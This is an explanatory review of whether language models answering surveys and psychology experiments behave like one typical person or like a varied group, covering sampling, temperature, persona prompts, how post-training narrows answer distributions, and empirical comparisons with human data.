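# Language models as stand-ins for human participants: one typical person or a group of individuals?

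## The question and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from an enormous body of text, to predict how a given passage continues. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. Much of that text records what people think and do, and since about 2022 researchers have put survey questions and psychology experiments to language models and treated the output as data about people. A simulated survey is cheap and quick, which makes it attractive for trying out a questionnaire before real participants see it. The practice is also spreading into commercial market research, as Wu and Xiao (2026) note in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*

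A survey of 1,000 people collects answers from individuals who differ in age, temperament and politics. A researcher who runs one language model 1,000 times also gets 1,000 answers, but it is an open question whether these represent one typical person asked repeatedly, a varied group, or something with no human counterpart. The difference matters most to researchers who want to know how divided people are or which opinions go together.

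Two papers shaped the practice. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote short first-person life descriptions from the records of real respondents to American surveys, gave them to OpenAI's model GPT-3, and collected answers from one simulated subject per real person. They called the result a silicon sample, a term that now covers any set of model-generated answers that researchers treat as answers from a sample of people. Their core assumption was that the model contains many distributions of opinion and that a suitable description selects the right one. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) simulated classic laboratory experiments instead of surveys. They proposed a "Turing experiment", in which a machine has to stand in for a whole sample of participants rather than pass for one person, as in Alan Turing's imitation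 game.

### How a model takes part in a study

The researcher first writes a prompt, the text that goes into the model. In Aher and colleagues' version of the ultimatum game, a bargaining experiment from economics, Mr. Wagner has $10 to divide and offers Ms. Huang $4, and neither gets anything if she refuses. The prompt ends just before her decision. The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend heavily on the prompt. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is a likely word after "Can you come" and "bananas" is an unlikely one, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses this.

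Researchers commonly get from probabilities to an answer in one of two ways. They can have the computer draw the next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, add it to the text and repeat, in which case another run may give a different answer. Or they can read off the probabilities of the permitted answers. Suppose "accept" has probability 0.45, "reject" has 0.30, and all other words share the remaining 0.25. Leaving out the other words and rescaling gives 0.60 and 0.40, the shares that a very long series of valid runs would approach. The probabilities of some commercial models are not available, so researchers run the same prompt many times and count the answers instead, as Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) explain in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*. Both methods give a response distribution, which is the share of answers that falls on each option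 of an item (one question, sentence or stimulus). A researcher can also ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. That is a different task from answering the item, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) treats the two separately.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Inside the model each candidate word has a score z, and the chance of drawing word i is

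P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the computer draws from the probabilities exactly as the model learned them, which is why many studies use that value. As T approaches 0 the likeliest word wins every time, and above 1 the probabilities move closer together. With two options at 0.60 and 0.40, a temperature of 2 gives 0.55 and 0.45, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.31. An option with a probability of 0.999 still comes up about 97 times in 100 at a temperature of 2. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) makes the general point: temperature only adds randomness to a distribution the model already has. It carries no information about why one person would answer differently from the next.

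To get different respondents, researchers use persona prompts, which describe the person the model should answer as. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, filled a template with race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Aher and colleagues varied only the name, combining 500 surnames with "Mr." and "Ms." to make 1,000 participants. Researchers usually treat each run under a persona as one draw from the answers that such people would give, then pool the draws. Argyle and colleagues took their descriptions from a national sample also because people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the country. Using the survey's mix of ages, races and parties corrects for that if the model has the right distribution of answers for each description.

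The choice of model also matters, because developers train models in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which predicts the next piece of text and can continue a passage in the voice of many different characters. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and can include training on curated conversations and reinforcement learning that rewards outputs according to human ratings (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026). Base models are awkward to use, though they might seem the better stand-in for a population. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a base model given the opening of an online questionnaire may write the rest of the questionnaire instead of answering it. The paper also notes that developers release most leading models without the base version.

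This leaves many decisions to the researcher. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) singles out four: the model, the temperature (or the amount of intermediate reasoning, for models that write it out), how much demographic detail the prompt includes, and how the answer scales are presented. Each finding about silicon samples is therefore about one combination of these choices.

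### One typical person, a group, or neither

Rodriguez and colleagues contrast a single "prototypical" human with a group of individuals who have idiosyncratic responses. If a model is like the single human, its answers are those of one typical person, however often the researcher asks. If it is like the group, its repeated answers are like answers from many different people.

The probability a model gives an answer can be read as describing one respondent or a group. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Suppose a model gives "yes, I agree" a probability of 0.9. Treated as one survey respondent, the model agrees, since yes is the more likely answer, while treated as a hypothetical population, it has 90 percent of its members agreeing and 10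 percent disagreeing. The probability alone doesn't show which treatment is right. Wu and Xiao distinguish how probable an answer is for one unknown person from how frequent it is across people, and hold that only a comparison with real data can show that the two coincide. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, favor the single-respondent reading. In their view, the variation between runs at temperature 1 shows how sure the model is of its response, so repeating a prompt resembles asking the same participant again.

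Rodriguez and colleagues point out, though, that no actual individual embodies the prototypical speaker. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 yes/no items, 60 percent of people choose the majority answer on each, and the answers are unrelated. Only about one person in 27,000 would then side with the majority on all 20. Real answers are correlated, so the actual share would be higher, but a respondent who is typical on every item can still be rare. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) accordingly drops the idea of a person and borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the impersonal "one", as in "what one says". On that account, a persona prompt brings out what one says in a particular group. The model would then supply one typical person per description, and its answers would differ between groups but hardly at all within them.

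A third possibility is a respondent that matches no human. Anthis and colleagues use the word "alienness" for output that looks human on the surface but comes from mechanisms unlike ours. Such a respondent could agree with people on broad measures and differ only on single items or on the relationships between items. Aher and colleagues named a more visible form "hyper-accuracy", in which simulated participants give correct answers far more often than real ones do. This third possibility needs a distinct pattern to test for, because otherwise it could explain any result that the other two don't. *Machine Bias* (2025) proposes one in which the answers on each topic cluster tightly in the wrong place and the error varies at random from topic to topic.

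Four quantities separate these possibilities.

| | Single-person reading | Group reading | No human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Near the human average on rating scales; the majority's answer on yes/no items | Equal to the human average | Can miss in any direction, and differently by topic |
| Spread | No wider than one person's wavering | As wide as among people | Too narrow or too wide, with no fixed rule |
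| Consistency of one respondent | High, and equally high across all runs | High within each simulated person, lower between them | Unlike a person's, for example perfectly rigid |
| Correlations between questions | Close to none across runs | The same as among people | Too strong, too weak, or between the wrong questions |

A typical person's answers on a rating scale can have the same mean as a whole population's, so the mean does little to show which of the two a model resembles. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), which describes models as an "average persona", therefore checks the mean and the spread separately.

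The spread of answers has two parts. Within-person variation is how much one respondent's answers change when the same question is repeated. Between-person variation is how much answers differ across respondents. People show both, so a simulated person who never changes an answer is no more realistic than one who answers at random. To measure either kind of variation, a researcher must first decide what counts as one respondent. A model has no natural unit for this, because each new run starts from the prompt alone and retains nothing from the last. One respondent could be a persona, a name, or a single conversation in which the model can still see its earlier answers.

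The correlation in the last row of the table depends on differences between respondents. If all the runs come from one person with fixed opinions, there are no differences to correlate. If that person wavers on each question separately, the wavering on one question is unrelated to the wavering on the other.

### Why matching percentages is not enough

In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 60 answer yes to both of two questions and the other 40 answer no to both. A model that answers yes to each question independently with probability 0.6 is then run for 100 simulated respondents. About 60 of them say yes to each question, which matches the survey percentages. But only 36 are expected to say yes to both, and 48 are expected to say yes to one and no to the other, which nobody in the survey did. A typical person with firm views, asked both questions 100 times, would give the majority answer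 to both every time, producing 100 double yeses.

The 24 missing respondents reflect a difference in covariance, a measure of how far the two answers go together. The share of respondents who say yes twice equals the product of the two percentages plus the covariance: 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 for the people, and 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 for the model. If question 2 simply repeats question 1, the variance of a single answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both cases. Among the people, all of it comes from differences between persons, whereas in the model all of it comes from variation within each simulated respondent. The model therefore matches the group's percentages but answers like one undecided person asked both questions 100 times, who would also say yes twice 36 times.

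The percentages for two separate questions also leave open how many people answered yes to both. If 60 percent say yes to each, anywhere from 20 to 60 percent may have said yes to both. In an example from Wu and Xiao, a researcher who knows how common credit-card debt and car loans are still cannot work out how many households have both. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, give the example of life satisfaction and happiness, where a simulation can have the right number of satisfied people and the right number of happy people even if they are not the same people. In politics, people who support one policy may tend to oppose another. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, therefore call matching single questions a low bar.

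The figure of 36 results from asking the questions separately with an identical prompt. If the prompt for question 2 includes the answer to question 1, the model can shift its probabilities, and in principle it could recover all 60. Wu and Xiao add a check for this design by reversing the order of the questions, which requires no human answers to the later questions. If the model's probabilities describe one population, each combination of answers must have the same probability in either order.

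### The kinds of test

The simplest test is to ask the model the same question many times, without a persona, and compare the spread of its answers with the spread among people. Another is to compare the model's average answers with human averages over many questions. Asking the model to estimate what percentage of people would give each answer tests something different, because a model could accurately estimate how divided people are and still give the same answer every time it is asked the question itself.

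Separating variation within a person from variation between people requires at least two answers from each respondent. Murthy and colleagues used an experiment in which people chose, on two occasions, which of 88 colour chips they most associated with a word. If one person's two choices are as far apart as the choices of two different people, the population is homogeneous, meaning that everyone draws on the same set of associations. If one person's choices are closer together, individuals differ in their associations. The same comparison works for simulated people. In a related check on names, Aher and colleagues tested whether a Ms. Huang who is more likely than average to accept a $2 offer from Mr. Wagner is also more likely to accept $3.

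Researchers can compare the answers of a whole panel of simulated personas with a real survey, including the correlations between questions. They can also check whether the panel's answers for subgroups are consistent with its answers for the whole group. In a real survey, the average of younger and older women's answers, weighted by the number of women in each group, must equal the average for all women. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* applies this requirement to simulated opinions.

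The most demanding test uses digital twins, simulated respondents that researchers build from data about real, identified people and check against those same people's answers. A simulated panel can have the right spread and correlations and still assign opinions to the wrong individuals. Because nobody is perfectly consistent, the fair benchmark is how well people reproduce their own earlier answers. Comparisons between small and large models, or between a base model and the assistant developed from it, can show whether a pattern belongs to language models in general or comes from a particular way of building them.

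## What the way models are trained leads one to expect

A base model learns to predict text by many authors, so its answers should resemble those of a group. Post-training then rewards some answers more than others, which can make the model's answers less varied and more like those of a single person.

### Base models as mixtures of authors

In the first stage of training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a passage. The penalty for each prediction is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to that token, so a confident wrong prediction incurs a much larger penalty than an unsure one.

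Suppose 100 people wrote the same opening words, and 60 of them continued with "yes" and 40 with "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.67. If it gives "yes" 0.99 instead, the average rises to 1.85, because it gave "no" a probability of only 0.01 and 40 of the texts continued that way. The average penalty is lowest when the probability of "yes" is 0.6, so training pushes the model's probabilities toward the actual shares rather than toward always predicting the most common answer.

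The model usually has no record of who wrote a passage. Predicting the next words well therefore involves working out what sort of author is likely to have written the words so far. If c is the text so far and x is a possible continuation, the best possible prediction is

q(x | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) p(x | a, c)

Here p(a | c) is the probability that author a wrote c, and p(x | a, c) is the probability that this author would continue with x. Each author's likely continuation counts in proportion to how likely that author is to have written c.

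*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, uses a version of this formula to argue that researchers should simulate people with base models, which Kang calls "Human–Language Mixture Models". In Kang's version, *a* stands for an author's whole state while writing, including beliefs and intentions as well as identity. Each fresh run is then like surveying a random person at a random moment. Kang claims only that a model behaves as if it kept track of the author's state, not that it holds an explicit list of authors.

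### Varied between conversations, consistent within one

The probability that an ideal predictor assigns to each possible author changes as the text grows. Suppose half of all authors support a policy and answer yes to 90 percent of questions worded in its favor, while the other half oppose it and answer yes to 10 percent. The predictor starts with a probability of 0.5 for yes. Once the text contains one yes, the author is a supporter with probability 0.9, and the probability of another yes is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two yeses it is 0.89, and with more it levels off at 0.90, the rate at which supporters answer yes.

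Each new conversation starts again at 0.5, and in about half of them the answers will become those of an opponent. Across many conversations, the answers vary as much between respondents, and as much within each respondent, as real people's answers would. This requires asking each respondent's questions in a single conversation, because a new conversation for every question would bring in a new author each time.

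Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, simulated this situation on a small scale. He imagined an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author: the first believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed everything in both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without identifying the authors. Of the articles the model produced, 31 percent fitted the first type of author, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98 percent of the time from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article.

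Each of the model's articles read like the work of a single author, but the articles contradicted one another. Andreas concludes that it makes no sense to ask what such a model as a whole believes, since beliefs belong only to the authors it imitates. Which author it imitates is settled gradually as it writes, because each randomly drawn word rules some authors out. Larger models trained on real text are less consistent within one text. In one of his examples, a version of GPT-3 wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and also that their mother had always made it for them.

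The same reasoning applies to persona prompts. A description with a few traits fits very many people, so a base model should give varied answers under a single persona. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, point out that two runs from the same short description may add incompatible details, such as different jobs. They do not count this as an error, because the two runs describe different people who both fit the description. To stay with one person, the researcher has to keep adding the new details to the prompt, or start from a long life story that fits hardly anyone else.

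### How far real base models fit the theory

The argument describes an ideal predictor with unlimited training on representative text. Kang tested how close actual base models come to this ideal by having them write the next turn in real conversations. One measure was MAUVE, which scores how closely the distributions of two collections of text match, from 0 to 1. On Reddit discussions and two collections of messages people sent to chatbots, base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and their post-trained versions scored lower. This is good evidence that the models' pooled output resembles the pooled writing of many people. It doesn't show that each simulated speaker stays the same person, because the models wrote only one turn per conversation.

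Another of Kang's comparisons suggests that base models can be too varied. For an ideal predictor, the average surprise per token, a measure of how improbable each token is under the model, should be the same for human text as for the model's own output. For a Mistral base model on Reddit, the average was 2.37 for human text and 2.85 for the model's own, so the model's text was more erratic. In dialogues about planning a trip, the two figures were nearly equal.

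### From many authors to one assistant

A common form of post-training gives each possible answer y a reward r(y), often based on human ratings, and adds a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then looks for the probabilities p that maximize

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p_base(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from the base model's probabilities. The number β sets how much that movement costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of what the best p looks like. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, which requires r(y) − β ln[p(y) / p_base(y)] to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

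p(y) ∝ p_base(y) exp(r(y) / β)

Training multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the base model splits 60/40 between yes and no, and the factor for yes is ten times the factor for no. The new weights are 0.6 × 10 = 6 for yes and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for no, so the trained model's probability of yes is 6/6.4, or about 94 percent. The table shows the results for the same 60/40 starting split under other rewards.

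| Factor for the majority answer, relative to the minority answer | Majority answer | Minority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal rewards) | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 94% | 6% |
| 100 (same rewards as for 10, half the β) | 99% | 1% |
| 1/10 (higher reward for the minority answer) | 13% | 87% |

At a 94/6 split, the variance of a single answer falls from 0.24 to about 0.06. The effect is larger over a whole questionnaire. On the hypothetical 20-item questionnaire, about one person in 27,000 gave the majority answer to every item. If post-training turned every split into 94/6, more than a quarter of the model's runs would do so.

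This example assumes that the majority answer earns the higher reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give a reason why it often might: people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar wording. The paper models the reward as the answer's true merit plus α ln p_base(y), where α measures the taste for the typical. If all the answers have equal merit, the optimum becomes

p(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

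Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favors whatever was already common. To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the answer that was more probable under a base model got the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. If α is 0.57 and β is, for illustration, 0.1, then γ is 6.7 and a 60/40 split again becomes 94/6. But the ratings were for assistant-style replies, and raters' preference for familiar phrasing may be weaker when the whole answer is "agree" or "disagree".

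Sharpening isn't automatic. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, note that two answers with equal rewards keep exactly the probability ratio they had in the base model. But if β is very low, for example 0.001, even a small difference in reward can leave practically one answer. Actual training can also sharpen the distribution more than the formula implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the network can't represent the ideal mixture exactly and β is small, training favors concentrating on a few outputs that are sure to earn the reward.

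The last row of the table matters for the single-person reading because a reward can also make a minority answer the model's usual one. Raters and developers want an assistant to be helpful, accurate and polite, and the answers they reward need not be those of a typical person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as bringing out and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model learned to simulate earlier. In the mixture formula, most of the weight p(a | c) then falls on one author, whatever the prompt contains. Kang and colleagues similarly argue that after post-training, the personality behind the text hardly depends on the context any more, although its goals still do.

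If training selects one author, that character could still be undecided on some questions and split 60/40 on them from run to run. Sharpening every answer instead pushes the model toward one answer on every question where rewards differ. Persona prompts may also work differently in the two cases. Kang argues that an assistant told to act as a user produces its interpretation of how users ought to behave, which would make a panel of personas one actor playing many roles.

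### Is a repeated prompt the same participant?

Abdurahman and colleagues use the temperature formula to argue that prompting a model repeatedly is like questioning a single respondent repeatedly. They add that the model's confidence in an answer is itself distorted, because models tend to answer opinion questions as if they had a correct answer. As a demonstration, they gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire about moral values 1,000 times, at the settings that allowed the most variation. Depending on the moral domain, the variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than among people from 19 populations. Pooling the populations increases the human variance, but hardly by enough to explain such a large gap.

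GPT-3.5 is a post-trained model, and for such models the objection is sound. Once rewards have turned a 60/40 split into 94/6, the 94 percent no longer estimates the share of people who would give that answer. Running the model more times only measures the 94 percent more precisely. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* likewise traces the problem to how the model samples each individual answer, and says the problem carries over into every total.

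The objection is much weaker for base models. Both kinds of model use the same temperature formula, so what their probabilities stand for depends on their training. An ideal base model is 60 percent sure that the next word is "yes" because 60 percent of the writers who fit the text would write it, so its confidence is also an estimate of that share. Part of the objection still applies to real base models, which may be unsure because they have seen too little text on a subject. If all beekeepers agreed on a question that the training text hardly covers, a model might still split 60/40, and repeated runs would show a disagreement that doesn't exist.

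### Is a model the average human?

Lin (2024), in *Language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues that the same model can produce many viewpoints, depending on the prompt, contrary to the common idea that it can act as only a single participant. This is compatible with what Abdurahman and colleagues argue, since they repeat one prompt and Lin is writing about different prompts. Lin also rejects the common idea that a model's answers can stand for those of the average person, calling it the "average human fallacy".

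Some of Lin's reasons apply to every model, including base models. The training text comes disproportionately from Western, educated and wealthy societies, from young people who express themselves in public, and from recent years. The mixture formula also gives far more weight to people who write a lot, and none to people who never write. Lin gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Mao Zedong was...", which a model trained only on English or on traditional Chinese text would probably continue more negatively than one trained only on simplified Chinese. Each model might be a faithful mixture of its own authors, so a base model can behave like a group of individuals without matching the group a researcher wants to study.

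Lin adds that even a model trained on perfectly representative text might not give the average answer, because it can reproduce a particular passage from that text or make something up. The knowledge that both kinds of model gain in training is a further difficulty. Kang and colleagues observe that base models make typical human mistakes, but less often than people do, and that no persona fully makes a model "unknow" what it has learned.

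Other reasons apply mainly to assistants. Developers build them to outperform people and to be accurate and helpful, while human thinking is full of shortcuts and errors. In the studies Lin cites, GPT-4 did better than people at detecting irony and at some probability puzzles but worse at recognizing a faux pas. This uneven profile doesn't look like an average. Lin's journal article *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* separates technical limitations, which engineering could remove, from conceptual ones. Uneven training text and the effects of rewards seem to be technical limitations. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that no individual embodies the prototypical speaker, and better training would not change this because it is a fact about people.

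### What the theory leaves open

Applying the sharpening formula to a survey question requires β and the reward for each answer, and outsiders know neither for commercial models. Depending on those values, a 60/40 split can stay the same, become nearly unanimous or reverse. The theory also doesn't guarantee that models end up too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on some datasets, some models give more varied answers than the people they should match.

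The mixture argument also doesn't establish how quickly a real model approaches the ideal, and a model may get some features of a population right well before others. Kang and colleagues expect it to learn word frequencies first, since every text contains evidence about them. A correlation between two personality traits is harder to learn, because the model has to learn how one kind of author would describe themselves on both traits, and there are far more such combinations than single traits. They note that correlations between traits are stronger among simulated people than among real ones, even though the answers on single traits match human norms well.

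## Asking one model the same question many times

Outsiders have to measure how far training has narrowed a commercial assistant's answers, because they cannot calculate it. They can do this by giving the model the same prompt many times and comparing the spread of its answers with the spread of people's answers.

### Counting answers and reading probabilities

At a temperature of 1, each run is an independent draw from the model's probabilities, so counting answers estimates the same quantity as reading those probabilities, but with sampling error. If the probability of "yes" is 0.6, the share of yeses in n runs has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is about 15 percentage points for 10 runs and 1.5 points for 1,000.

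Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, compared repeated sampling with reading the response probabilities directly. They used 100 persona prompts and a questionnaire of 30 moral questions, each answered with a rating from 0 to 5. They told the models to begin each reply with the rating, so the probabilities of the six digits gave the whole response distribution. For the smallest OpenAI models in the study, they also collected 50 replies to every question under every persona at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The variation among these replies agreed well with the variation calculated from the probabilities. OpenAI's system returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so Costa and colleagues gave any missing digit the lowest probability on the list, which slightly overstates the spread.

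Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are harder to handle. The probability of an answer a is then

P(a) = Σᵣ P(r) P(a | r)

where r is one possible passage of reasoning. Such a model could be certain of its answer after every passage and still split 50/50 overall, because half of the passages lead to yes and half to no. Nobody can list all the possible passages, so researchers have to run the model and count. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, give this as one reason for sampling.

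Repeated runs can miss rare answers. An answer with a probability of 14 percent has about a 5 percent chance of never appearing in 20 runs, so 20 identical replies don't prove that the model has only one answer. In 1,000 runs, an answer would need a probability of only about 0.3 percent to have the same chance of never appearing.

### Early results with GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran an early large test. They used the 14 studies that would work as plain text from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated 28 psychology studies with thousands of people. GPT-3.5 completed each survey about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. In six of the 14 studies, at least 99 percent of the runs gave the same answer to a question that the planned analysis depended on. For example, they had planned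 to compare the moral views of liberals and conservatives, but there were no liberals among the 1,030 runs. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste, politics and morality almost as uniformly as if each had one correct answer.

Park and colleagues then asked the questions again with the answer options in reverse order. The table shows the results for six of the nine questions that had received nearly uniform answers.

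| Question | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kiss from a favorite movie star, or $50? | 51% kiss | 100% kiss | 100% kiss |
| A 1% chance of the kiss, or a 1% chance of the $50? | 47% kiss | 100% kiss | 54% kiss |
| Is it permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people? | 17% yes | 0% yes | under 1% yes |
| Travel to a distant store for a discount on an expensive item? | 32% yes | 100% yes | over 99% yes |
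| Political orientation | 38% liberal, 23% conservative | over 99% conservative | over 99% liberal |
| How much praise for a helpful side effect of a business decision? | 1% chose the most praise | over 99% chose the most praise | 4% chose the most praise |

For six of the nine questions with uniform answers, at least 90 percent of runs still gave the original answer after the options were reversed. On the political question, however, nearly every run chose the last option on the list in both orders, which was "strongly conservative" the first time and "strongly liberal" the second. A typical person would not move from one end of the political scale to the other because the options were reversed.

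In the original order, the model's uniform answer matched the most common answer in Many Labs 2 on only four of the nine questions. For example, 68 percent of people said they would not make a trip to get a discount on an expensive item, but the model answered that it would in every run.

An experimental effect can also look far stronger in simulated participants than in humans simply because the simulated participants' answers hardly vary. Psychologists often report Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation within the groups. In one study, people judged an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat. Many Labs 2 found a d of 0.78 for this effect, while GPT-3.5 produced a d of 9.25. A standard deviation one-twelfth the size would make d twelve times as large, even if the difference between the averages stayed the same.

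How much GPT-3.5's answers varied depended on the question. When the trolley problem involved diverting the trolley instead of pushing a man, the model answered that the action was permissible in 36 percent of runs.

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) found the same unevenness across models in a game where two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they request, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the request shows how many steps ahead a player has reasoned. The 108 people in the original experiment typically chose 17. Gao and colleagues ran eight models 1,000 times each at a temperature of 0.5, and found about the same results at 1. Most of the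 more advanced models chose 19 or 20, some of them in over 98 percent of runs.

GPT-3.5 was the exception. Its requests covered the whole range and varied more than people's did. This variation might support the group reading if it reflected differences in how far ahead players think, which the game is meant to measure, but the model's explanations suggest that much of it came from misreading the rules. They often gave 12, 15 or 16 as the highest request that would guarantee a profit, when the right answer is 20, though such explanations are an imperfect guide to how a model arrives at its output. The distribution also shifted when the researchers changed the language of the instructions or told the model to answer as a "rational" player. All eight models' distributions differed significantly from the human one.

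### Matching an average without matching any question

In *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024) used the probabilities GPT-3.5 assigned to each answer instead of counting its answers over many runs. Their human participants played a reference game. For example, a speaker might say "blue" when the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The word fits two objects, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so a listener may infer that the speaker meant the blue square. The researchers wrote 100 versions of the game with different colors, shapes and textures, and 302 people each played four of them, two as the speaker and two as the listener.

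For each version, Franke and colleagues calculated the model's probability for each option. They then adjusted the probabilities with a temperature-like setting and a rate of random errors, both fitted to the human data. Even after this adjustment, the probabilities failed a statistical test of fit in both roles. The model's answers varied from version to version in ways that people's did not. A standard theory of how people interpret such remarks, which gave the same probabilities for every version, passed the test on the same data.

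The result changed when the researchers averaged over all the versions. They tried three ways of averaging. All three fitted the speakers' choices, but only one also fitted the listeners' choices. That method counted how often each type of answer was the model's most likely answer to a version, then adjusted the resulting shares.

A model's average can match people's even when its answers to each version of a question don't. Suppose people split 70/30 on each of 100 versions. A model that always gives the first answer on 70 versions and always gives the second on the other 30 also averages 70/30. But its answers vary only with the wording, while people disagree with each other about the same version. A researcher who looks only at the average would mistake a model that acts like one wording-sensitive respondent for a divided population.

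### Results from 2026

Kamath and colleagues tested whether newer reasoning models give more varied answers. Their 210 items each pair a situation, such as "A drought occurred in the region", with a possible effect, such as "The crops perished". Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each effect was, from 0 to 100. Eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, rated every item 30 times at their default temperatures.

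Gemini 3's ratings were less spread out than people's on all 210 items, and the other models' ratings were almost never more spread out. An unusually varied group of participants can't explain the difference. When 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their answers had roughly the same spread as the first group's, and the two groups' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98.

On each item, the ratings from people in this study clustered around a single peak rather than splitting into opposing camps, and they varied more when the effect was neither very likely nor very unlikely. The models therefore missed a mild form of variation, in which people broadly agree but differ in degree. The models also rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, where people differed most.

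The written reasoning contained more signs of uncertainty than the ratings did. Of 100 sampled reasoning passages, 90 considered other things that might have happened. Gemini 3 also wrote longer passages for items on which people disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.50, but this uncertainty hardly showed in the variation of its final answers. Kamath and colleagues also compared low and high reasoning settings on 30 items and found no significant change in any model's median rating. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought the distribution closer to the human one, but the match was still much weaker than the match between two groups of people.

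The most extreme result came from a follow-up with Claude Opus 4.6. On a typical item, the model gave the same number in all 30 runs, whether the researchers set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. At the low and medium settings, every reply was ten tokens long, which suggests the model answered without reasoning. Kamath and colleagues left these results out of their main comparison because they could not tell what had happened inside the commercial system, but these are still the replies a researcher using that system would have received.

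*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* found equally rigid answers in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The study used 60 sentences about abilities, such as "Mike can bake a cake", with "even" or "only" added. "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests Mike is a poor cook, while "only Mike" suggests he is a good one. In the study, 108 people rated the person's ability from 1 to 5, using one of four layouts of the scale. The model rated every sentence 20 times in each layout at a temperature of 1.

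| | People's average rating | Model's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "even" | 2.07 | 1.41 |
| Sentences with "only" | 4.31 | 5.00 |

The model reproduced the direction of the effect but exaggerated it. All 2,400 of its ratings for "only" sentences were 5. Twenty identical replies to one prompt would be weak evidence that the model gives only one answer, but these ratings cover 30 sentences in four layouts. If the model had a substantial chance of giving another rating across these prompts, that rating would very likely have appeared at least once.

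Other models vary more. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, with ten runs per question. For four of the models, it compared the variation between runs at a temperature of 1 with the variation among people. GPT-5.2 showed 72 percent of the human variation, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 percent, Gemma 4 14 percent and Claude Opus 10 percent. GPT-5.2's variation was closer to that of people than to that of Claude Opus, so measuring one model's spread reveals little about another's.

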